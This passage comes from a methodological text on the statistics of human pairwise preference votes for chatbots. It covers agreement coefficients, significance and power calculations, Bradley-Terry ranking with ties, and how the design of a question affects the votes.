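Some researchers avoid the problem by estimating chance agreement differently. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, uses Kilem Gwet's AC2 coefficient and reports values from 0.52 to 0.87 between people. In Gwet's approach, expected chance agreement is small when one answer dominates. The version for unordered answers would give 0.995 for the 200 pairs in *PairPref*. That value matches the impression that the annotators agreed, but it hides the lack of evidence about exceptions. The same version gives 0.27 for the invented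 example, where Fleiss' kappa is 0.17, so researchers shouldn't compare the two coefficients or apply the same scale of labels to both.

### What kappa measures in a preference study

The prevalence problem is a case of a more general result, which is easiest to see when there is no tie button. Suppose that workers come at random from an annotator pool, that a share pᵢ of the pool prefers A's response on item i, and that the average of pᵢ over all items is m.

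1. Two workers agree on item i if both choose A or both choose B. The probability is pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², which equals 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. The average of pᵢ² over the items is m² plus the variance of the shares, Var(pᵢ). The average observed agreement is therefore 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2Var(pᵢ).
3. Two votes from different, randomly chosen items agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², or 1 − 2m(1 − m). This is the expected agreement.
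4. Subtracting gives 2Var(pᵢ), and the most that anyone could gain over chance is 2m(1 − m).

So

kappa = Var(pᵢ) / (m(1 − m)).

Kappa is the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between items. Landis and Koch mention the same connection when they compare kappa to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical scores. When voters can also choose a tie, kappa is the sum of the between-item variances for the three answers divided by the sum of their values of m(1 − m), where m is an answer's overall share of the votes.

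| How opinion is divided | A's share of votes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60:40 for A on every item | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| 90:10 for A on half of the items, 70:30 for B on the rest | 60% | 70% | 0.375 |
| Everyone prefers A on 60% of the items and B on the rest | 60% | 100% | 1 |
| 95:5 for A on every item | 95% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Everyone prefers A on half of the items and B on the rest | 50% | 100% | 1 |

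In the first row, more people prefer A on every prompt, yet kappa is 0. In the last row, kappa is perfect, but neither chatbot is ahead. Kappa depends on whether the winner changes from prompt to prompt, but people can prefer one chatbot overall without the winner ever changing.

For a given number of votes, a low kappa even makes A's average share more precise. If n people vote on each of N items, the variance of that share is

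m(1 − m) / (Nn) × (1 + (n − 1) × kappa).

With 200 items, three votes each and a true share of 60%, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 2.0 percentage points if kappa is 0 and 3.5 points if kappa is 1. At a kappa of 1, annotators agree on every item, so the second and third votes add no information and the study has 200 useful votes instead of 600.

Individual items are another matter. If researchers want to know on which prompts A is better, they need the votes to reflect the items. The correlation to expect between one panel's vote shares and those of a fresh panel of the same size is

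n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa).

With a kappa of 0.17 and three voters per item, the combined vote has a reliability of only 0.38 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Reaching 0.8 would take 20 voters per item. Low kappa therefore weakens the labels on individual items much more than it weakens the claim that A wins 60% of the votes.

The same formula explains why some published reliability figures look much better than others. *MedBench v5* reports 0.74 for its three human annotators, but this is the reliability of their average rating and corresponds to 0.49 for a single annotator.

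The labels in the 95:5 row are good, since almost any worker would choose A on any item. Kappa is 0 because the votes are stored under the systems' names, and the winning name hardly ever changes. Suppose the researchers store the same votes as "response 1" and "response 2", with A as response 1 on a random half of the items. Raw agreement is still 90.5%, but expected agreement drops to 50%, and kappa becomes 0.81. In the 60:40 row, the same change only raises kappa from 0 to 0.04, because those labels are weak under any name. Researchers who want to know whether people can tell the better response from the worse one should use the neutral names. Either way, they have to report what the categories were.

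### Is agreement overrated?

Lee and colleagues found kappas as low as 0.1 in their ChatEval experiments but could still rank their systems. They cite an argument that Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) develop in *Agreement is overrated*. Most agreement coefficients come from tasks with a correct answer, such as labelling parts of speech. If two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about a text, it's unrealistic to expect identical judgements. Researchers who applied the usual scales would have to discard most human evaluations of generated text.

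Amidei and colleagues think it matters more that judges rank texts consistently than that they give the same scores. A strict judge and a lenient one may never give the same score but still put the texts in the same order. They therefore recommend reporting a correlation next to the agreement coefficient. In their clearest example, three experts rated 5,822 picture captions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which is too low to be acceptable on Krippendorff's scale, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation measure, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third systematically gave higher scores than the second, and the second higher than the first.

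Krippendorff objects that a correlation measures only whether one judge's scores predict another's, while reliable data require the scores to be the same. That requirement seems too strict for ranking captions, because a constant difference between judges doesn't affect the order. The choice of gamma is more questionable, because it leaves out every pair of texts that either judge scored equally, and a four-point scale produces many such pairs. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations. In one of their other cases, three native English speakers reached a perfect gamma for fluency with a kappa below 0.4, but they had judged only ten questions.

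The argument is also much weaker for pairwise votes than for ratings. A worker who has to choose between A and B can't be strict or lenient. If two workers choose A equally often, the ordinary correlation between their votes equals kappa, so reporting the correlation as well adds nothing. Gamma would still be higher. For the 100 remarks in Artstein and Poesio's example, kappa is 0.35, the ordinary correlation is 0.36 and gamma is 0.67. A tie button again allows some personal style, since one worker may use it more readily than another.

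The variance formula is a better reason not to worry about low kappa in pairwise votes, but it assumes that the votes are real preferences. Low agreement can also come from careless workers or an unclear question. Suppose careful workers would reach a kappa of 0.35 on a two-way question, with A and B equally popular overall. If 30% of the votes are random clicks, kappa falls to 0.17. A kappa of 0.17 could therefore reflect real differences in taste or workers who weren't reading. Random clicks also pull the win rate towards 50%, so at the same 30% rate, a true share of 60% would come out as 57%.

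Lee and colleagues found signs of both problems. The seven workers behind the 54 clearly worse choices had a negative average kappa with other workers, which looks like guessing, though the researchers note that a few such workers could turn up by chance in a study of that size. They also link ChatEval's low agreement to its unspecific instructions. Researchers can find such problems by calculating agreement for each worker and each question and looking into the low figures, instead of using a single cut-off to accept or reject the whole study.

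### What studies report, and what they should

Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from text generation conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 of them (18%) gave any information about agreement, though 16 of those were from the last three years of the period. Nine of the 24 used a coefficient that didn't suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa for numerical scores. Raw agreement was the most common measure. Three papers reported a kappa without naming the version, and almost none gave the number of items behind the figure. The average was 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha, both below Krippendorff's lower limit. The survey covers all kinds of generated text and ends before the current chatbots, so its percentages shouldn't be taken to describe work in 2026.

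*CWF* (2026), a study of AI-written popular science, gives much more detail, including ordinal alpha with intervals from 5,000 resamples of the rated units and other reliability measures. It also resampled the participants to see how much the ranking depended on them, and its own system ranked in the top two in 96.8% of the resamples. That check bears more directly on the claim about systems than any agreement coefficient does.

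For a pairwise study, readers need to know:

- how many items had several votes, how many people voted on each, and whether they voted independently
- the raw agreement and the exact name of the coefficient, with an interval
- whether the categories were system names or neutral labels, and what happened to ties and missing votes
- which answers people disagreed about.

One can also calculate kappa for each answer against all the others. The invented example has an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.24. The figures for each answer are 0.17 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.11 for ties, so the workers agreed least about when two replies were equally good.

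## Statistical theory: significance tests for paired preferences

In the invented example, A gets 106 majority labels and B gets 50. A's lead could be real despite the workers' low agreement, but it could also be due to chance, since another 200 prompts or another set of workers would have given somewhat different counts. A significance test calculates how likely a lead at least as large as A's would be if neither system were better.

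### Stating the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis assumes that there is no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers fix a threshold in advance and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is lower. The usual threshold is 5%. The test should normally be two-sided, so that a surprisingly large lead for B also counts as extreme.

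For chatbot votes, "no difference" can mean that the two systems are equally likely to win the majority label on a new prompt, or that they get equal shares of people's votes. Suppose again that A wins 110 items by two votes to one and B wins 90 items by three votes to none. A leads on labels by a margin that could easily be luck (p = 0.18), but B leads on votes by more than five standard errors. Both results are correct because the tests check different hypotheses, so researchers should choose the hypothesis before they see the votes.

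Researchers also have to decide how far the result should generalise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. If researchers want to make a claim about people in general, they must also treat the workers this way, because other workers might have voted differently.

Many papers skip these steps. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey of text generation papers in which only 23% reported a statistical analysis of their results and 13% stated their hypotheses. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, states the null hypothesis that people have no preference and tests it with the sign test, the simplest suitable method.

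### The sign test

*WavAlign* takes the majority label of each item, counts items without a majority as ties, and drops all ties. If people have no preference, each remaining label is like the toss of a fair coin.

The invented example has 156 decisive labels, so the null hypothesis predicts about 78 for each system. The standard deviation is √156 / 2, or 6.24. A has 28 more labels than predicted, which gives

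z = 28 / 6.24 = 4.5.

The exact version of the test sums the binomial probabilities of all results at least this lopsided. The two-sided p-value is about 0.00001, so luck in the choice of prompts is a poor explanation for A's lead.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the same test in another form. Its usual purpose is to compare two programs that answer the same questions, each either right or wrong. Questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out. If only the first program is right on b questions and only the second on c, the test statistic is

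χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

With 106 and 50 this is 20.1, the square of the unrounded z. McNemar's form is convenient when people judge each response separately, for example as acceptable or not. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes how to hide a detectable watermark in AI-written text, uses McNemar's test to check whether the watermark makes a model answer in the wrong script. On 52 questions only the watermarked version made this mistake, and on 39 only the ordinary version did. With a small correction for whole-number counts, χ² is 1.58 and p is 0.21.

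### What happens to the ties

The sign test drops items with no winner, so it gives the same p-value whether there were 44 of them or 4,400. In the second case, A would win only 2.3% of all items and B 1.1%, so few users would notice the difference. In practice, many votes can be dropped. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes on the public voting site Arena were ties and another 17.0% were for "both are bad". An analysis of decisive votes leaves out both groups, so it doesn't show that voters often found neither answer good enough.

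One way to keep the ties is to score each item +1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 otherwise. In the example the average is 0.28, a lead of 28 percentage points over all 200 items, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 40 points. With the standard error calculated under the null hypothesis, z is again exactly 4.5. Ties therefore add almost nothing to the evidence about which system is better, but they greatly affect the size of the difference.

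*TextSeal* reports the same result with a trinomial test, which models wins, losses and ties together. Three annotators compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 6,000 questions. The majority preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the other 79% of items had no winner. A binomial test on the decisive labels gave a p-value of 0.54, and the trinomial test gave practically the same value.

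Splitting each tie evenly between the two sides and then running a binomial test is less suitable. In the invented example, this changes the counts to 128 and 72 and lowers z to 4.0, because the formula treats the 44 evenly split ties as if they were random tosses.

Ties are most useful when researchers want to show that two systems are about equally good. A p-value of 0.54 doesn't show this, since a very small study would also produce high p-values. *TextSeal* uses two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers first choose the largest difference they consider negligible, here five percentage points of all items. They then test whether they can reject a lead of five points or more in each direction. Overall the difference was 0.38 points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.4, so the two versions passed. Arabic narrowly failed, because its interval reached 5.2.

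This conclusion depends on the margin and on what counts as a tie. With so few decisive labels, a five-point gap could mean 13% against 8%, with one version winning 62% of the decisive labels. *TextSeal* also treats ties as evidence that annotators couldn't tell the answers apart, but 706 of those ties were items with three different votes. The only options besides the two answers were "both good" and "both bad", so at least one person on each of those items preferred one of the answers.

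### Three votes on one prompt

Votes on the same prompt are correlated, because if A's reply is bad, all three workers are likely to notice. Tests that treat the votes as independent therefore give values of z that are too high. In the invented example, A has 310 of the 486 decisive votes, which gives z = 6.1 in such a test. Scoring all 600 votes as +1, 0 or −1 gives z = 6.3.

The correct calculation first averages the scores within each prompt. AAA becomes 1, AAT becomes 2/3, AAB and ATT become 1/3, and so on. This leaves 200 numbers with an average of 0.223, the same lead of 22.3 percentage points as before. Their standard error is 4.2 points instead of 3.6, so

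t = 22.3 / 4.2 = 5.3.

The 600 votes carry as much information as about 420 independent ones. A still leads convincingly, and the result is stronger than with majority labels because the averages keep the vote margin on each item.

Treating the votes as independent can change the conclusion in a closer contest. Suppose all three workers always agree, and A wins 110 prompts and B wins 90. Counting votes, 330 to 270, gives p = 0.014, which looks like good evidence for A. But the second and third votes on each prompt add no information, so the test should count prompts, which gives p = 0.16.

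Miller found the same problem in automatic tests with related questions. Standard errors that allowed for the grouping were about three times as large as the ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The standard errors in the invented example are about 16% too small.

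Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found almost no such effect on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). People there rarely submit the same prompt twice, so the result doesn't carry over to a study in which three workers vote on every prompt.

Prompts can also resemble each other. The 200 questions from Vinyals and Le include both "are you a leader or a follower?" and the same question with the nouns reversed. Sedoc and Ungar grouped prompts whose votes correlated above 0.6 across their experiments and averaged the scores within each group.

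Averaging within prompts doesn't account for workers who judge more than one prompt. In Sedoc and Ungar's setup, the 600 votes on a pair of systems could come from as many as 60 people or as few as three. Suppose that two votes by the same person on different prompts have a correlation of only 0.05, perhaps because some people always like the chattier system. If everyone judges ten prompts, the correlation adds 45% to the variance of A's lead. If three people judge all 200, it makes the variance about 11 times as large. The votes may still show which system those three people prefer, but three people are too few to represent the public.

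### Why an ordinary chi-squared test is wrong

Researchers sometimes put the pooled wins, ties and losses into a table and run a chi-squared test. In the example, the row for A would be 310, 114 and 176, and the row for B would be 176, 114 and 310. The test gives χ² = 73.9, exactly twice the square of the z-score of 6.1, because every win for A appears again as a loss for B. The test assumes that the two rows come from separate samples, but the second row contains no new data.

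Another version compares the three totals with an equal split of 200 each, which is the wrong null hypothesis. If A and B each got 250 votes and there were 100 ties, neither system would be ahead, but the test would give a highly significant result (χ² = 75) because there were fewer ties than wins for each system. Both versions also treat the three votes on a prompt as independent.

### Permutation and bootstrap tests

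A permutation test avoids most assumptions about the distribution of the votes. If it makes no difference which system wrote which reply, the names A and B are interchangeable on every prompt. Researchers can therefore see what luck would produce by swapping the names at random:

1. Subtract B's votes from A's on each prompt and add up the results. In the example the total is 134.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands on heads, swap the names on all three votes, so that AAB becomes BBA.
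3. Calculate the total again.
4. Repeat the last two steps, say, 10,000 times.
5. Count how many totals are at least as far from zero as 134, in either direction. The p-value is that number plus one, divided by 10,001.

In the example, the shuffled totals have a standard deviation of 27, so 134 is about five standard deviations from zero. Fewer than one shuffle in a million would reach it. Each shuffle has to swap all the votes on a prompt together, because swapping them separately would reduce the standard deviation to 22 and bring back the inflated z of 6.1.

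The paired bootstrap resamples prompts instead of swapping names, which makes it convenient for calculating an interval:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take all three votes along with each prompt and calculate A's lead.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
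4. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

For the example, this gives an interval of about 14 to 31 percentage points. The same draws can give an interval for any other figure, such as the win rate with ties counted as half wins. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* uses this method for win, tie and loss rates, with whole dialogues as the unit. To get a p-value from the bootstrap, researchers have to subtract the observed lead from every prompt's score before resampling, because otherwise the resamples are drawn from a population in which A really is ahead.

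Dror and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less effective for small test sets because it assumes the sample resembles the population. They recommend the bootstrap or a permutation test whenever the distribution is unknown and the dataset is small enough to resample, as a set of a few hundred prompts is.

Permutation tests and bootstraps that treat prompts one at a time don't account for the same workers judging several prompts. If a different group of three workers judges each batch of ten prompts, researchers can swap or resample whole batches instead. With 200 prompts, that leaves only 20 units, so the result will be less certain.

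### When to use the Wilcoxon test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, from 1945, uses more information than the sign test but less than a test on the actual scores. It ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero.

Majority labels all have the same size, so ranking them adds nothing to the sign test. Net votes from three workers can have a size of one, two or three, and the signed-rank test on them gives z = 4.9 for the example. But 80 prompts tie for the lowest rank, and software has to correct for these ties. The ranking also gives a unanimous win nearly four times the weight of a two-to-one win. That's hard to justify if the claim is about the share of prompts that a system wins, since a unanimous vote may mean only that all three workers slightly preferred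 the same reply.

The test is easier to defend when each person reports the strength of a preference, as on *HAL*'s scale from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B", and researchers trust the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Researchers should still combine several people's answers to the same prompt before ranking. If B wins rarely but by large margins, the differences aren't symmetrical, and a low p-value may reflect that asymmetry rather than a general preference.

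### A model with prompts and workers

If researchers know who cast each vote, they can estimate the effects of prompts and workers together. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest a mixed-effects logistic regression for comparisons with several votes per person or per item. For decisive votes, the basic model is

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = β + u + w.

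Here β is the overall preference for A, u is A's extra advantage on a particular prompt, and w is a particular worker's leaning towards A. The model treats u and w as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero. The null hypothesis is β = 0. Researchers can add a term for whether A appeared first to account for position bias.

The model estimates A's chance of winning for a typical worker and a typical prompt, which differs slightly from A's win rate among all votes. If β is 0.4 and the combined prompt and worker effects have a standard deviation of 1, A's chance of winning is 60% in the typical case but about 58.5% overall.

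Card and colleagues suggest leaving out ties or splitting them between the systems. An ordinal version of the regression can instead keep ties as a middle answer between a win for A and a win for B. In either case the study needs enough workers to estimate how much workers vary, and an estimate from only three is very unreliable.

Sedoc and Ungar use a different model, item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the difference in quality between two systems together with how well each prompt reveals that difference, so a prompt that every chatbot answers well has little influence. They found that the prompts that best separated strong systems differed from those that separated weak ones. The model has no worker effects, so it doesn't replace the mixed model when a few people cast most of the votes.

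### How many items a study needs

A study can also be too small to detect a real difference. Its power is the probability of a significant result if the systems really differ by a given amount, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, the number of decisive items needed to detect a true win rate of p is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

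Since ties don't count towards this number, the study has to start with more items:

| True win rate on decisive items | Decisive items needed | All items, if 22% have no winner | All items, if 79% have no winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 783 | 1,004 | 3,720 |
| 60% | 194 | 249 | 922 |
| 65% | 85 | 109 | 404 |

The third column uses the invented example's share of items without a winner, and the last column uses the share in *TextSeal*. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of items needed. With 156 decisive labels, the invented study had 80% power only for true win rates of about 61% or more.

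Small studies that find a significant result also tend to exaggerate the winner's lead. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer the newer of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the newer system needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant win, so every study of this size that correctly finds a winner overstates its lead. If only significant results get published, readers will see only exaggerated leads.

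Card and colleagues surveyed papers from a 2019 conference and found that the most common design for human ratings was three workers and 100 items. Using rating data from several other studies, they estimated that this design was usually too small to detect differences between systems of less than a fifth of the scale. That estimate is for ratings, so it doesn't translate directly into a win rate.

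Wilson Lee's more recent guidance on pairwise votes gives a slightly simpler formula, which requires 785, 196 and 87 decisive votes for the three win rates in the table. It recommends estimating the lead with a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In its example, a pilot of 50 votes with a 56% win rate leads to a requirement of 731 votes for 90% power.

But 50 votes are too few to estimate such a small lead. The 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so the number of votes needed could be anywhere from about a hundred to many thousands. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences. A team can then choose the smallest difference that would affect its decision, whatever the pilot showed.

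The win rate in the formula has to match the unit of the test. If 60% of people prefer A on every prompt and there are no ties, the majority of three voters prefers A on 64.8% of prompts. A study could detect the preference for A with 88 prompts and three votes on each (264 votes), or with 194 prompts and one vote on each. If prompts are cheap and the only aim is to compare whole systems, new prompts are therefore a better use of money than extra votes. Researchers still need repeated votes to measure agreement and to label individual items.

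Lee also suggests a curated set of prompts if the budget is too small for an open-ended one. Preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena, so the same number of votes could detect smaller differences. However, a win on selected tasks may not hold for what users ask.

Researchers should fix the number of items before they begin. If they keep adding votes and stop as soon as p falls below 5%, they will eventually find a "significant" difference between identical systems. Calculating power afterwards from the observed lead doesn't help either, because, as Card and colleagues point out, it only restates the p-value.

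### More than two systems

Ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Researchers can test each pair separately, or fit one model to all the votes. The most common model is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength xᵢ. In the notation of Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, with πᵢ = exp(xᵢ), the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

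Only differences in strength matter, so researchers can set one system's strength to zero. In the invented example, A's decisive labels outnumber B's by 106 to 50, or 2.12 to 1, a difference in strength of 0.75. If B beats a third system C by 3 to 2, the model predicts that A will beat C by 3.18 to 1 (2.12 × 1.5), a win rate of 76%. It can make this prediction even if nobody has compared A with C, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

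The Bradley-Terry model's main assumption is that one number per system can explain every pairing, so it can't represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rankings also depend on the method used. On the 200 questions from Vinyals and Le, Lee and colleagues ranked Blender first of ten systems by the number of opponents it beat, a count that ignores how narrow each win was. Blender came only fifth with Bradley-Terry and fourth with TrueSkill, a method developed for ranking video-game players.

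The basic model has no place for ties. A simple solution is to count each tie as half a win for both systems. Two older extensions give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge can't see a difference in strength smaller than a threshold η. With ν = exp(η), the probability of a win is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ),

and a tie takes whatever probability is left after a win for i and a win for j. Roger Davidson's model from 1970 instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

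P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

In both models, ties are most likely between equally strong systems, but the strengths have different meanings. If the 44 items without a winner are treated as ties, the difference in strength between A and B is 0.75 in Davidson's model, 0.61 in Rao and Kupper's, and 0.58 when each tie counts as half a win. Researchers shouldn't compare strengths from leaderboards that treat ties differently.

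*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes Rao and Kupper's argument that a model without ties wastes information. The argument is more persuasive when comparing many systems than when comparing two. A tie between A and B doesn't help decide which is better, but if A often ties with C and nearly always beats D, the ties help to place C above D.

Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter wasn't enough for Chatbot Arena. The predicted ties were off by more than 10%, because some pairs of systems tied more or less often than their strengths implied. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced the error about a hundredfold. A study with ten systems and a few hundred votes per pair may not have enough data to estimate so many extra parameters. Sedoc and Ungar cite Dras's *Evaluating Human Pairwise Preference Judgments* (2015) on how little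 agreement there is about handling ties.

Researchers can get intervals for the strengths by resampling the data and refitting the model. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems for Indian languages, did this 500 times and ranked one system above another only if their 95% intervals didn't overlap. For two systems with equally wide, independent intervals, this rule corresponds to a significance threshold of about 0.6% instead of 5%. An interval for the difference between the two strengths would show directly whether the systems differ. The resampling also has to account for repeated judgements by the same person. Each listener in that study judged 150 sentences, and resampling single votes would treat those judgements as independent even though they share one listener's habits.

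If all ten systems were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at a 5% threshold would produce about two false winners on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.11%. Holm's method from 1979 gives the same protection but finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

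The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of significant results that are false positives, rather than the chance of any false positive. It is better suited to a first search for promising systems than to declaring a winner. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to all pairs, including those a researcher might not report.

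Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of items a study needs. With the Bonferroni threshold for 45 pairs, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 417 decisive items per pair instead of 194. A study that compares two systems on ten questions also needs more items after correction. In Dror and colleagues' 2017 conference sample, 110 papers needed a correction because they used several datasets, but only three made one.

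| Data | Suitable method | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One majority label per prompt, ties dropped | Sign test, or McNemar's test | Prompts are independent |
| One label per prompt, with a claim that the systems are equally good | Two one-sided tests, with ties kept | The researchers chose a sensible margin in advance |
| Several votes per prompt | Permutation test on each prompt's net votes | Under the null hypothesis, the names are interchangeable on every prompt |
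| Several votes per prompt, with an interval for the lead | Paired bootstrap over prompts | The prompts resemble those the claim is about |
| Ordered strengths of preference, combined for each prompt | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Under the null hypothesis, differences are symmetrical around zero |
| Votes from known workers who each judge many prompts | Mixed-effects logistic regression | Prompt and worker effects are roughly normal, and there are enough workers |
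| More than two systems | Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, with a correction for multiple tests | One strength per system explains all pairings |

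## Experiments on how the question is asked and who answers it

Votes depend on the wording of the question, what the workers see and who the workers are, and several teams have deliberately varied these. Most of them used chatbots that are now obsolete. Their findings about the people who vote should stay useful for longer, but the older studies often compared a sensible reply with a nonsensical one, and choosing between current chatbots' replies is rarely that easy.

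### The wording of the question

Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings for ACUTE-Eval, their method of comparing whole conversations. Workers read one conversation between two people and another between a person and a weak chatbot that kept repeating itself. About 20 workers answered each question, and the researchers measured how many gave the more popular answer.

Four of the questions were about how interesting the speakers were. Agreement was 86.7% when workers had to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and 81.5% when they only had to say who was more interesting to talk to. It fell to 70.8% for "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" and to 69.6% when they had to name the more boring speaker. Li and colleagues conclude that wording matters, and in the rest of their work they used the questions with the highest agreement.

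The evidence for any particular wording is weak. A gap of 17 percentage points between two sets of 20 votes could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2), and the best result among several wordings is likely to have benefited from chance. The agreement scale also effectively starts at 59% rather than 50%, because that is the average share of votes the more popular answer gets when 20 people click at random. Most importantly, all the votes on a topic were about a single pair of conversations, which the researchers had picked by hand because the human should obviously win. A question that works well for that pair may not work for comparing two good chatbots.

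Li and colleagues also ran A/A tests, in which the same chatbot appears on both sides. The results were close to 50:50 for all three questions they checked. This suggests there was little position bias, but random clicking would give the same result, so an A/A test can't show that workers notice real differences.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a more controlled test, though not with chatbots. People compared short drives through a simple grid, where a vehicle earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They could prefer the drive that earned more points or the one with better decisions, which wasn't always the same drive. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended criterion, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some settings. Training people to apply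 a criterion worked better, but in a follow-up, people trained on one criterion didn't carry it over to a new task, perhaps because the training had tired them.

The question "Which response is better?" similarly lets workers choose the criterion. How much this matters seems to depend on the rest of the design. Smith and colleagues compared the BlenderBot model trained on dialogue datasets with the version that wasn't, and asked workers about preference, humanness and interestingness. When workers chose between replies during a live chat, the dialogue-trained model won 82%, 84% and 75% of the turns after the first, respectively. When other workers compared finished conversations, it won 70%, 54% and 59%. A researcher who used the second design and asked only about humanness would have found almost no difference between the models.

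### Turns, conversations and self-chats

On the preference question, Smith and colleagues' five methods gave the full BlenderBot these win rates against a version with shorter replies, a smaller version and the version without dialogue training:

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a reply at every turn of a live chat | 74% | 49% | 93% |
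| Compare two finished chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot as good or not | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one chatbot from 1 to 5 after a chat | 58% | 60% | 71% |

In a self-chat, a model plays both sides of the conversation. The last two methods don't produce votes, so the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of the two models at random and counted how often each model's rating was higher.

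The highest figure in each column belongs to a different method. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing replies turn by turn if one model often fails to make sense, and comparing whole conversations if the difference between the models only shows over time. They also say that supporting this advice would take many more pairs of models.

The 93% win rate is partly due to the counting rule. The dialogue-trained model won 82% of the turns after the first, but the table shows the share of conversations in which it won most of those turns. Like majority voting, this winner-takes-all rule amplifies a lead. If the five turns were independent and the model had an 82% chance of winning each, it would win 96% of the conversations. The rise from 82% to 93% is therefore not evidence that the rule measures quality better. The same rule raised the win rate from 67% to 74% in the length comparison and lowered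 it from 52% to 49% in the size comparison.

Some of the figures in the size comparison also come from few conversations. The live chats produced an average of 231 votes per question and pair of models, usually six from each conversation, or about 38 conversations. With 38 conversations, a result of 49% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it doesn't conflict with the 60% from ratings.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows which model was really better. Smith and colleagues assumed the full BlenderBot was, and they chose the turns and the counting rule that separated the models most. A method that makes workers overvalue long replies would do very well by this standard.

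Self-chats are cheaper because nobody has to talk to the chatbots first, and they usually give similar results. But Li and colleagues found one serious exception among their seven chatbots. In chats with people, a model from the company Hugging Face beat a simple baseline by 55% to 45%. When both talked to themselves, it lost by 74% to 26% because its conversations quickly broke down, and it fell from the middle of the ranking to last place. Self-chats can therefore reveal real weaknesses that users might never encounter.

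Evaluators can also compare more than two chatbots in the same conversation. In *FFAEVAL*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) had students talk to five at once and pick the best reply at each turn. All five then continued from the chosen reply, so that none had to answer a message meant for another. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.98 with separate human ratings for English chatbots and 0.99 for Chinese ones, compared with 0.55 and 0.84 for pairwise votes on whole conversations. With only five systems per language, though, a few changes in ranking make a big difference to the correlation. Ma and colleagues also treated the ratings as the correct answer, so they tested which method best reproduces ratings, not which is closest to what people want.

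### Votes against scales

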